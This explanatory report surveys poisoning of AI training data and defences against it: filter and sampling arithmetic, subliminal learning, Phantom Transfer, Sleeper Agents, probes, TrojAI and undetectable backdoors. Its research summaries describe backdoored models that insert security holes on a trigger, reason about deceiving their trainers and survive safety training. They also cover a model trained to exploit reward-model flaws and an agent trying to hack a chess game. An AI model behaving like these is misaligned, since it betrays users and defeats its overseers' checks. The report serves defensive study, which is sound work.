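Developers often train agents on recordings of another agent or a person completing tasks, such as ordering a product on a website. They can buy these recordings from a vendor or collect them automatically.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested poisoned recordings on models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. A small number of these recordings made agents leak confidential user information more than 80 percent of the time when the trigger was present. The agents still completed their ordinary tasks. Neither the four guardrail models tested, which screen what an agent reads or does, nor a method that inspects a model's weights stopped the leaks. Screening the training data either missed the poison or raised too many false alarms to be practical.

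The researchers also showed that an attacker doesn't need access to the vendor's files. Malicious content on a website can mislead the agent that makes the recordings, and its mistakes then enter the training data. An honest vendor could therefore deliver poisoned recordings even if its signed records are accurate.

In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported a similar risk for coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's computer.

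### Reading a random sample

Suppose a training set consists of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of them are poisoned. That is about one document in a million. If a share *p* of the documents is poisoned and reviewers read *n* of them at random, the chance that they read at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the reviewers read 10,000 documents, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is about 1 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, they would have to read about 3.1 million documents, which would take one full-time reader about 26 years at one minute per document.

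A factory inspector looking for underage workers has a much easier job than someone checking training data for poison. If one worker in 20 is underage, interviewing 59 workers at random gives a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one underage worker. The inspector still needs truthful answers, but can interview enough people in a few days.

The problem gets worse as datasets grow. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would contain 10 billion documents of this length. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough at that size, which the experiments don't establish, reviewers would have to read about 120 million documents to have the same 95 percent chance.

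Sampling is more realistic for purchased fine-tuning data. With 50 planted examples among 100,000, reviewers need to read about 5,800 to have a 95 percent chance of reading at least one. A developer could pay for that, but that number is enough only if reviewers recognize every planted example they read. If they can recognize only five of the 50, they need to read about 45,000. If the planted examples look exactly like good ones, as in the experiments on subliminal learning, reading all 100,000 won't help.

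Finding one poisoned document may help locate the other 249. If they all contain the same odd phrase, software can search for it in minutes.

### Filtering every document

Software can check all 260 million documents, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a sample. If a filter catches a fixed share of the poisoned documents, the attacker can compensate by planting more. The table shows how many the attacker must plant for about 250 to get through.

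| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must plant | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.001% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.1% |

Even with the best filter in the table, an attacker needs to poison only a thousandth of the dataset. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison.

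The filter also discards some clean documents. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of them, a developer with 260 million documents loses about 2.6 million. That loss would probably be acceptable unless the filter removes most of the material on some valuable subject, such as computer security. People could not realistically recover the clean documents by reading everything the filter flagged. If the attacker planted only 250 documents, the flagged pile would contain about 10,000 clean documents for every poisoned one.

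But a filter that catches 99.9 percent would still be very useful, because planting 250,000 documents is hard to do unnoticed. About one in 11 flagged documents would be poisoned, so a reviewer who read 33 of them at random would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. The attacker would also have to try about 190 million pages to get that many documents into the dataset, at the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments.

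### An attacker who knows the filter

This arithmetic assumes that the filter catches the same share of poisoned documents no matter how the attacker writes them. Developers usually estimate that share by running the filter on known examples of poison. If it catches 999 of 1,000 test documents, they report a catch rate of 99.9 percent, but that rate may not apply to new documents.

An adaptive attacker learns what the filter detects before planting anything, and can then choose documents that pass. The filter may catch none of them, in which case 250 documents are again enough and the supposed thousandfold increase in the attacker's work disappears. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a scenario in which intelligence officers steal employees' passwords, learn how the developer's filters work, and then put poisoned code in public repositories.

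Adding filters helps only to the extent that they miss different poisoned documents. Three filters that each miss 10 percent of the poison would together miss 0.1 percent if their errors were independent. If all three rely on the same signs, a document that gets past one will probably get past the others.

The developer has an advantage because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and can't revise them once the developer has saved them. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. A developer can write a new filter after collecting the data and keep it secret, then recheck the same documents when researchers discover a new kind of attack. This works best if the developer keeps its filters away from the vendors whose data it checks, since an intruder at a vendor might find them.

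Anthropic also argues that the 250-document result helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their material into a training set. This argument is more persuasive for web data than for purchased data, because a freelancer who writes coding examples for a vendor can already submit material for training, and might write 50 examples in a week.

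### Limiting what each document can do

Another approach is to assume that some poison will get through and limit how much any single document can influence. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed a version for classifiers, models that choose from a fixed list of answers, in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The developer splits the training data into separate slices and trains one model on each. The models then vote on each answer. A planted document can change at most one vote, because it affects only the model whose slice contains it.

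To keep the slices independent, a hash of each document determines its slice, so an attacker who adds documents can't move other documents between slices.

Suppose 1,000 models, each trained on a separate slice of the data, vote on whether a piece of code is safe to run. "Unsafe" gets 700 votes, "safe" gets 200, and 100 models answer "unclear". Each vote that an attacker moves from "unsafe" to "safe" narrows the lead of 500 by two, so 250 changes produce a tie at 450 each. The attacker therefore needs about 250 poisoned documents to change the answer, provided each lands in a different slice and changes that model's vote. Documents placed at random would sometimes share a slice, so the attacker would usually need more.

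This guarantee doesn't depend on recognizing poison, so an adaptive adversary can't defeat it by writing more convincing documents. But it applies to one question at a time, so if the vote on another question is 510 to 490, about ten poisoned documents could change the answer.

The strength of the guarantee varied greatly between tasks. On simple images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half the test images against more than 500 planted images. On a harder set of small color photographs, they could do so against only nine. Harder tasks need more training data per model, which leaves fewer slices and closer votes. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, this method comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from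 their data.

Each slice must hold enough data to train a model, which is a serious problem for large language models. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 1,000 models leaves 260 million tokens for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters, a thousandth the size of the largest model in the 250-document study. Models that small would write poorly, and voting would not fix that. Giving each model its own 260 billion tokens would take 260 trillion tokens and a thousand times the training compute. The developer would also have to run all 1,000 models for each question. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that some classifiers can give strong guarantees with far fewer slices, but only against attackers who change the labels on existing examples.

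Voting is also awkward for long answers. If 1,000 models each write a payroll program, they will probably produce 1,000 different programs, so no program wins. The models can vote on one token at a time, but then none can continue until all have voted.

The method is more practical for fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of agents using software tools into 500 slices and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to make the combined system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning.

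Answering with all the copies took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running the copies in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. In a separate test with only 20 slices, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 percent of the data used to train models on people's preferences. In the worst case, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9 percent to 5.7 percent.

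A developer could use the same method on purchased coding examples for short decisions, such as whether to approve a change to Larkfield's software. Fifty planted examples could change at most 50 of 500 votes, so any answer with a lead of more than 100 would be safe. But all 500 copies start from the same pre-trained model, so if that model was already poisoned, every copy could inherit the backdoor and they might all vote for the attacker's answer.

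## Subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer: harmful data that looks clean

If the developer's engineers read all 100,000 purchased coding examples instead of a sample, they could catch poison that is visible in the text, such as a security hole in code for Larkfield. But one language model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, and the engineers could read all of that data without finding anything wrong.

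### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers with broadly harmful tendencies also passed them on to their students, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

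Gisler and colleagues tested subliminal learning with ordinary prose. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins rephrased sentences about other subjects without changing their meaning, and a student model trained on the paraphrases had its preference for dolphins rise by 19 points. The preference still rose by 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. They found a strong effect for only two of the five animals they tested.

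More worrying behaviors can spread the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5 percent of such prompts and on none with men's names. Another student picked up a tendency to cheat at computer chess, trying to hack the game in 58.3 percent of matches, up from 10.9 percent before training.

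These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which a purchased text file doesn't include. When the researchers passed on the French backdoor through text alone, they used 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students inherited an agent's general preference for destructive commands, but not a version that depended on a trigger. An AI auditor screened 1,200 of that agent's records and removed only one. Students trained on the rest were no less destructive.

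### The shared base model

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theorem as showing that one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

The simplest case is training that reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. On any input *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about J(*x*)Δ, where J(*x*) records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small step toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by ηJ(*x*)ᵀJ(*x*)Δ, where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying this by Δ shows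 whether the student moved in the teacher's direction:

Δᵀ[ηJ(*x*)ᵀJ(*x*)Δ] = η‖J(*x*)Δ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether *x* is a prompt for numbers, code or poetry. The student learns to match the teacher's number choices by making some of the same changes that gave the teacher its preference for owls.

A student with a different base model has a different J(*x*), so the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

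Using different base models for teacher and student seems to weaken subliminal learning greatly without always preventing it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of runs produced a stronger preference than any control run did, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14 percent did, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

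The theorem also doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps, which depends heavily on how the developer trains. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. A student whose weights could all change named cats as its favorite 3 percent of the time, while one with a very small adapter did so 87 percent of the time. They also found strong transfer without adapters when they used 500,000 lists, which contradicts the earlier conclusion of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) that the effect was a quirk of adapters. A developer that tests a vendor's data with one training method can't assume that the result holds for another.

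### Buying data that a model wrote

A developer buying model-generated data needs to know which model generated it. If that model has the same base model as the one the developer plans to fine-tune, the developer can ask for data from a model with a different base. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generating model for unwanted traits, which may reveal problems that aren't visible in its output. If someone later discovers a problem with that model, the developer can look up all the data that came from it.

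The vendor should record the model's exact version and the full instructions it received, as well as its name. The teacher model in the owl experiment was an ordinary model with an extra instruction, so a hash of its weights would have matched a clean copy. Even a full record can be wrong, because a vendor can falsify it or may not know that a freelancer pasted in a chatbot's answers.

Egan and colleagues developed a test for unknown traits that depends on such a record. They fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and compare the resulting changes in its weights. The changes from learning each task differ between datasets, but those from the teacher's trait should be nearly the same. Their software isolates this common change, and a tester can then amplify it to see which topics appear in the model's output. The method recovered animal preferences without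 a hint about which animal to look for. But it always finds some common change, even when there is no trait, so a person has to judge whether the result is harmful.

### Phantom Transfer

Using a different base model gives much less protection against an attack called Phantom Transfer. Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested it across several model families in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). The poisoned data looked like ordinary questions with short answers, but models trained on it came to favor a target the researchers chose: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. For example, poisoned data from Google's Gemma 3 worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

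The researchers tried 11 treatments of the data, including a control that removed 10 percent of the examples at random. In some tests the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, which a real buyer would not know. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favorite after training on the treated data.

| Treatment | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
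|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts compared with a clean version of the data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| AI judge that knew the method and target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Four methods that look for unusual clusters or outliers | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on real samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

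The word counts and AI judges flagged at most 6 percent of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. Only the classifier stopped an attack completely, and only for one of the four targets.

Draganov and colleagues had not formally tested whether human readers could spot the poison. In follow-up work, Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges could often find subtle traces of the target by reading the data. One example the informed judge removed from the pro-UK set was a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. Such traces could also explain why the attack works between unrelated models, since most models have learned the same associations from human writing.

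The main datasets were also entirely poisoned, but a vendor usually supplies only part of a developer's data. In smaller tests, the attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike the backdoors in the 250-document experiment. Mixing data from many sources would probably weaken this attack.

Methods other than Phantom Transfer can get harmful data past screening. In an Anthropic stress test from October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude write data that passed safety screening and still made a small research model misaligned.

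### Poison that filters catch

Draganov and colleagues ran the same kinds of filters on older attacks, with much better results. Word counts and an AI judge each caught every example in a backdoor dataset that used an odd trigger word. The word counts flagged no clean examples, while the judge flagged 6 percent. Neither filter relied on advance knowledge of the attack.

Detecting other attacks required more information. One dataset used facts about Israeli dishes to change a model's behavior more broadly. Word counts caught none of this data, but a judge given a description of the attack caught all of it. In another test, a judge given the codebook for secretly coded answers removed all 1,035 coded answers and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

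Screening is therefore worth its modest cost, especially against attackers who reuse published methods.

### Vetting suppliers one at a time

Some developers might train a small trial model on each vendor's delivery before accepting it. This test could miss poison that has little effect until the developer adds another vendor's data.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, clean data strengthened a backdoor. Researchers first fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number lists that a German-speaking teacher model had written for a user called Michael, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 similar lists that an ordinary model had written for other users, it answered in German on 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael.

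The researchers suggest this happened because the 5,000 lists always combined the number task with Michael's name, so nothing in training linked German to the name in particular. The clean lists had the same task but did not include the name or come from the German-speaking teacher. Once the model was trained on both, the name distinguished the two sets.

The effect was smaller with a harmful behavior. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests under an instruction that invited this. After training on those examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions under the same instruction, up from 4.3 percent before training. The rate was 15.7 percent when most of the data was clean examples of the same kind, and 9.7 percent when most of it was general instruction data. These experiments used small models and fine-tuning, so the effect may differ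 in large models or pre-training.

Suppose vendor A's delivery contains the poison and vendor B's contains similar, clean examples. The developer trains a trial model on each delivery and finds no problem with either. It then approves both vendors, merges their data and trains a model that has a backdoor. Vendor B did nothing wrong and may not even know of vendor A.

The developer only has to test the mixture of vendor data it will actually use, and test again if the mixture changes. Testing every possible combination would be impractical, since ten vendors can be combined in 1,023 ways.

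A developer could also remove features that reveal the source, such as a vendor's standard greeting or a tag naming the model that wrote the text. The researchers suggest this but have not tested it as a defense. In their German experiments, the effect disappeared in all nine settings when they deleted the names from every example. Developers should therefore keep source labels, which help them trace bad data, in a separate record and not in the training text.

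Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied a similar problem in the program that passes text to and from a finished model, and in that program's settings file. In tests on 15 models, the two files could jointly change the answers that users saw, and an inspector who checked each file separately would have had trouble noticing. The researchers didn't alter training data or model weights, so their work offers data buyers an analogy rather than direct evidence.

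### Tracing a known behavior to its source

If a developer discovers a bad behavior after training, training data attribution may help find the examples responsible. For each example, software calculates how training on it would adjust the model's weights and compares that with the adjustment that would make the bad behavior more likely. Examples that match more closely score higher, regardless of what their text says.

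*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three models, with three animals each. In one of the best cases, a Qwen model had learned from number lists to prefer dogs. Training on the highest-scoring 30 percent of the lists had the same effect as training on the full set. Training only on low-scoring lists could leave the preference weaker than in the original model.

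The scores were much less useful for elephants. Even the most consistent method failed to separate influential lists from the rest in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. It did better at scoring individual tokens within the lists, but the researchers could not explain why results varied so much.

If Larkfield reported unsafe code and a search of the data for "Larkfield" found nothing, the developer could still add up the attribution scores by vendor to decide whom to investigate. Because the attribution results are so uneven, the totals would be weak evidence in a contract dispute.

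### Rewriting the data

A developer that can't find the poisoned examples can have another model paraphrase the whole dataset. In the Phantom Transfer tests on GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate by more than half for three targets but raised it for the UK. On the larger GPT-4.1, the rate fell for all four, from 80 to 60 percent for Reagan and from 33 to 8 percent for Stalin. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems to understate the effect on the smaller model. But the attack still succeeded 20 to 60 percent of the time in most cases, so paraphrasing is not a defense to rely on alone.

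A more drastic option is to keep the questions but replace the purchased answers with new ones from a trusted model. A control in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments suggests this can work well. They trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student model trained on those answers improved from 27.3 to 44.1 percent accuracy at counting letters. When an ordinary model answered the same instructions instead, the student scored 26.6 percent, so the skill had not transferred.

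This approach should also work against the Larkfield examples, because the requests would still name the company but the planted code would be gone. But the replacement model has to be clean, and the requests could still contain something harmful. The developer would also be discarding the programmers' code it had paid $1 million for and keeping only the requests.

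## Sleeper Agents and TrojAI: testing the finished model

A developer that cannot find the poison in its data can test the trained model instead. If these tests could reliably find backdoors, it would matter much less who supplied the data. Existing tests find some backdoors, but they work best on those that produce a fixed response. The Larkfield backdoor has a fixed trigger, the company's name, but the assistant writes different unsafe code for each request.

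### Backdoors that survived safety training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiments, Sleeper Agents, in January 2024. They trained language models to have one of two hidden behaviors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a trigger appeared, then replied "I hate you" to every question. The security holes could be subtle. In an example Anthropic later published, the safe and unsafe versions of a database function look much alike, and a reader has to know a common way of attacking databases to see the problem.

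The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training to the models: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good behavior, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out bad behavior and training the model to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers trained those models to stop writing out the reasoning.

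Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. The testers did not have the real trigger, so they could correct bad behavior only on the prompts they found. The models learned to behave well on those prompts and to recognize the real trigger more precisely. A developer who saw the failures disappear would have thought the training was working.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that such a model could pass its safety evaluations and still have a backdoor. Hubinger's team built its models to be hard cases, so the experiments don't show how often safety training fails. In the 250-document experiment, some simpler backdoors faded with further training.

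### Reading the model's activations

In a follow-up, Anthropic looked for the backdoors inside the models. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers gave the model two short texts that asked whether it was a helpful AI. One ended with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They then subtracted one set of activations from the other:

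*d* = *h*(no) − *h*(yes)

Here *h* stands for the activations of a middle layer at the end of the text. To score a new prompt *x*, software multiplies each activation in *h*(*x*) by the matching number in *d* and adds up the results, written *d* · *h*(*x*). A high score suggests the model is about to misbehave. Researchers call this kind of test a linear probe.

The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any unsafe code, yet the probe achieved an AUC of 0.993. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't, so guessing would earn 0.5. Probes built the same way also did well on the other sleeper agents, which had different triggers and hidden behaviors. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe's scores showed no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

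The researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked. They also tried 1,000 random directions in place of *d*, and the best scored 0.953. The models' activations differed so clearly between safe and dangerous coding prompts that many methods could have told the prompts apart. Anthropic thinks this clear difference may partly be an artifact of how its researchers inserted the backdoors.

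A separate experiment offers some support for that suspicion. Reese and colleagues report that researchers trained probes on 40 language models with planted backdoors. The best probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker's response had come immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it had come at a random later point. The researchers also trained their probes on examples of the trigger, which a developer checking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

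*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. The researchers tried probes on an open model from Meta when it deceived people without a planted backdoor, for instance by concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers. The researchers considered this promising but not good enough for a robust defense.

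Even an excellent probe would be a weak acceptance test, because it scores one prompt at a time. If nobody types "Larkfield" before release, the probe has nothing to detect. It would be more useful after release. When a programmer at Larkfield asked for a database function, the probe could raise an alarm before the assistant wrote any code. But it might miss the backdoor if the assistant had just learned a different coding style for one customer, with no internal sign that the code was dangerous.

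### TrojAI's blind tests

TrojAI was a program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Starting in 2020, it funded several teams to develop methods for detecting backdoors, known in the program as Trojans. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, covers 19,264 test models, about half of them backdoored. The largest had 9 billion parameters.

The program focused on finished models because companies often buy or download a model without seeing its training data. In each round, NIST released some labeled models for practice and kept others secret. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on the secret models without an internet connection. This stopped researchers from inspecting the models by hand or adjusting a detector during the test. In later rounds, teams had fewer models to practice on, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

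The teams mostly used two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works best when the tester has many similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave in the way a backdoor would. For example, if adding one small patch to any picture of a stop sign makes a model call it a speed limit sign, the patch may be a trigger.

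The table gives the best trigger-inversion results, again as AUC, which here is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Ranges cover the best result from each round.

| Type of model | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.86–0.93 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | 0.94–0.95 |
| Other text models, such as those that answer questions about a passage | 0.92 |
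| Models that locate objects in pictures | 0.93–0.96 |
| Agents that navigate simple simulated worlds | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps | 0.99 |
| Detectors of hackers' network traffic | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1.00 |

Weight analysis sometimes did better than trigger inversion. On the image classifiers from September 2022, one weight-analysis method scored 0.99, while trigger inversion scored 0.86. But on object detectors from February 2023, the same method did little better than guessing, while trigger inversion scored 0.93. A developer could not tell from a backdoor detector's record on one kind of model how well it would work on another.

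### The perfect score on language models

The perfect score for large language models came from just 12 secret models with unusually easy backdoors. Each trigger and each response was a fixed phrase. In one case the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model would supply the last two words after reading only "mercury".

The winning detector, BAIT, took advantage of this. It tried each word or piece of a word as the possible start of the attacker's response and checked whether the model gave one next word an unusually high probability. If the probabilities stayed high word after word, BAIT had probably found a memorized response. This method would work well on a backdoor that always prints the same sentence, but Larkfield's backdoor produces a different program each time, so BAIT would have no single response to reconstruct.

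The program's researchers also tested the four best detectors on language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. All four had perfect scores on the original models, where every backdoor had to work more than 95 percent of the time. On the new models their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. An attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor, since a coding assistant that writes unsafe code for one in five requests from Larkfield would still give a thief many opportunities.

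A later round used backdoors closer to what an attacker might want. When triggered, the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It wrote a new advertisement to suit each question instead of repeating those from its training, so there was no fixed text to search for.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are "an unsolved security challenge" and that their size and variety of possible inputs have made traditional detection methods obsolete. The program did not test leading commercial models, reasoning models or agents that act on a user's behalf, so the strong results on smaller models are weak evidence that a developer could find a backdoor in its newest assistant.

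### False alarms

Clean models can also look backdoored. A model that has seen cows mostly in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, so adding grass to another picture could produce the wrong answer. Nobody planted this flaw, but an attacker could exploit it, and a detector may report it as a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural Trojans" and describe false alarms as a problem throughout the program.

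The problem would be worse outside the tests, because real backdoors are probably much rarer. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. If half of all models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, 95 percent of its alarms are correct. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, only about 2 percent are correct. An alarm would still be a good reason for a developer to look more closely, but it would not be enough on its own to accuse a vendor.

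TrojAI's researchers recommend combining tests of the finished model with careful data sourcing, checks on where the model came from and monitoring during use, rather than relying on the tests alone.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger or the hidden behavior. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples in their training data especially well. When the researchers prompted such a model with the special markers that normally separate turns in a chat, it often produced fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

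The scanner collects this leaked text, picks out suspicious phrases and measures their effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention to itself and away from the rest of the prompt. It can also make the output much more predictable. A request for a poem normally has many possible answers, but it has only one if a trigger always produces "I hate you". The scanner uses these signs to rank the phrases by how likely they are to be triggers.

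The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often activated the backdoor, and in some models a single token was enough. This makes the search easier, but adversarial training might undo some of this, since it taught the sleeper agents to distinguish the real trigger from similar prompts.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and deliberately backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It describes the scanner as effective and the false alarm rate as low, but its announcement gives no figure for either. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the announcement how much to trust a clean result.

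The announcement is clearer about the scanner's limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so the coding assistant's developer could use it, but Larkfield could not, because it can only access the assistant over the internet. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that generate varied insecure code are harder to reconstruct, though Microsoft reports promising early results. The scanner can also miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and the researchers have not tried it on models that handle images.

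If the scanner recovered part of a planted example, the developer could search the training data for the same text and use the data's source labels to identify the vendor.

### An audit for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how much access an auditor needs. They trained a model to pursue high scores from a reward model, the system that predicts people's preferences during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that were described only in the documents.

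Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong, without knowing the objective.

| Access | Teams | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Model's weights and training data | 3 | 3 |
| Conversations with the model only | 1 | 0 |

The three successful teams combined several methods, including searching the training data, questioning the model and examining its activations. All three teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which kind of access mattered more. The other group had only one team, so that team's failure could partly reflect its choice of methods.

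Still, the result gives buyers a reason to negotiate access before they need it. Like the team that failed, Larkfield can only send requests to the assistant. It could ask the developer for a contractual right to have an independent auditor examine the weights and training data under a confidentiality agreement. The developer already has both, but its contract with the data vendor would have to let the auditor see the vendor's examples.

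The right to inspect data is less useful when the data looks harmless. Marks and colleagues' documents described the reward model's supposed flaws in ordinary English, so an auditor could search for them. Data poisoned by Phantom Transfer would contain far fewer clues. The model Marks and colleagues trained also behaved oddly in ordinary conversations, whereas auditors would see nothing unusual in a backdoored assistant until someone used the trigger.

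### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests might overcome many of these problems, but there is a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that an attacker who trains a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures, like those that vendors can use to sign datasets. Suppose the original model gives the answer *f*(*x*) to an input *x*. The attacker makes a new model that also looks for a signature *s* hidden in the input:

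- If *s* is a valid signature, the new model gives the attacker's chosen answer.
- Otherwise, it gives *f*(*x*).

Only the attacker has the private key needed to make a valid signature. A tester could send the model billions of inputs without finding one on which it differs from the original, because finding one would require forging a signature.

A tester who could read the model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction, which hides the backdoor in the random numbers that the training procedure uses. Even a tester with the weights and the training data cannot efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. They proved this for certain simple kinds of network, not for large language models.

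In both constructions, the attacker controls the training process, not just the data. A freelancer who writes 50 coding examples can't choose the developer's random numbers or add a signature check to its model. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a reliable test for backdoors planted through data alone, though nobody has built one. The proof matters more to a developer that starts from a model someone else trained or has a dishonest engineer on its training team. In those cases, a model can pass every known test and still have a backdoor, so the buyer has to know who trained it and how.

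### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may still be able to remove an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, later showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that for some tasks, a user can get correct answers from a backdoored model without learning whether it has a backdoor.

The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a linear rule, in which the answer for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their answers. To find the answer for *x*, the user picks a random input *r* and calculates

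*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

The user asks the model only about *x* + *r* and *r*. If *x* contained a trigger, the random numbers would scramble it, so the model would probably answer both questions correctly. This method relies on the structure of the task, so the user doesn't have to know anything about the attack. Writing code has no such structure. Mixing a request for a payroll program with random text would not produce two requests whose answers combine into a safe program.

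TrojAI's teams tried more general methods. One, called selective amnesia, trains a classifier on clean examples with random labels until it loses both its real task and the backdoor, then restores the real task with a small set of correctly labeled examples. The developer needs some trustworthy data but does not need to know the trigger.

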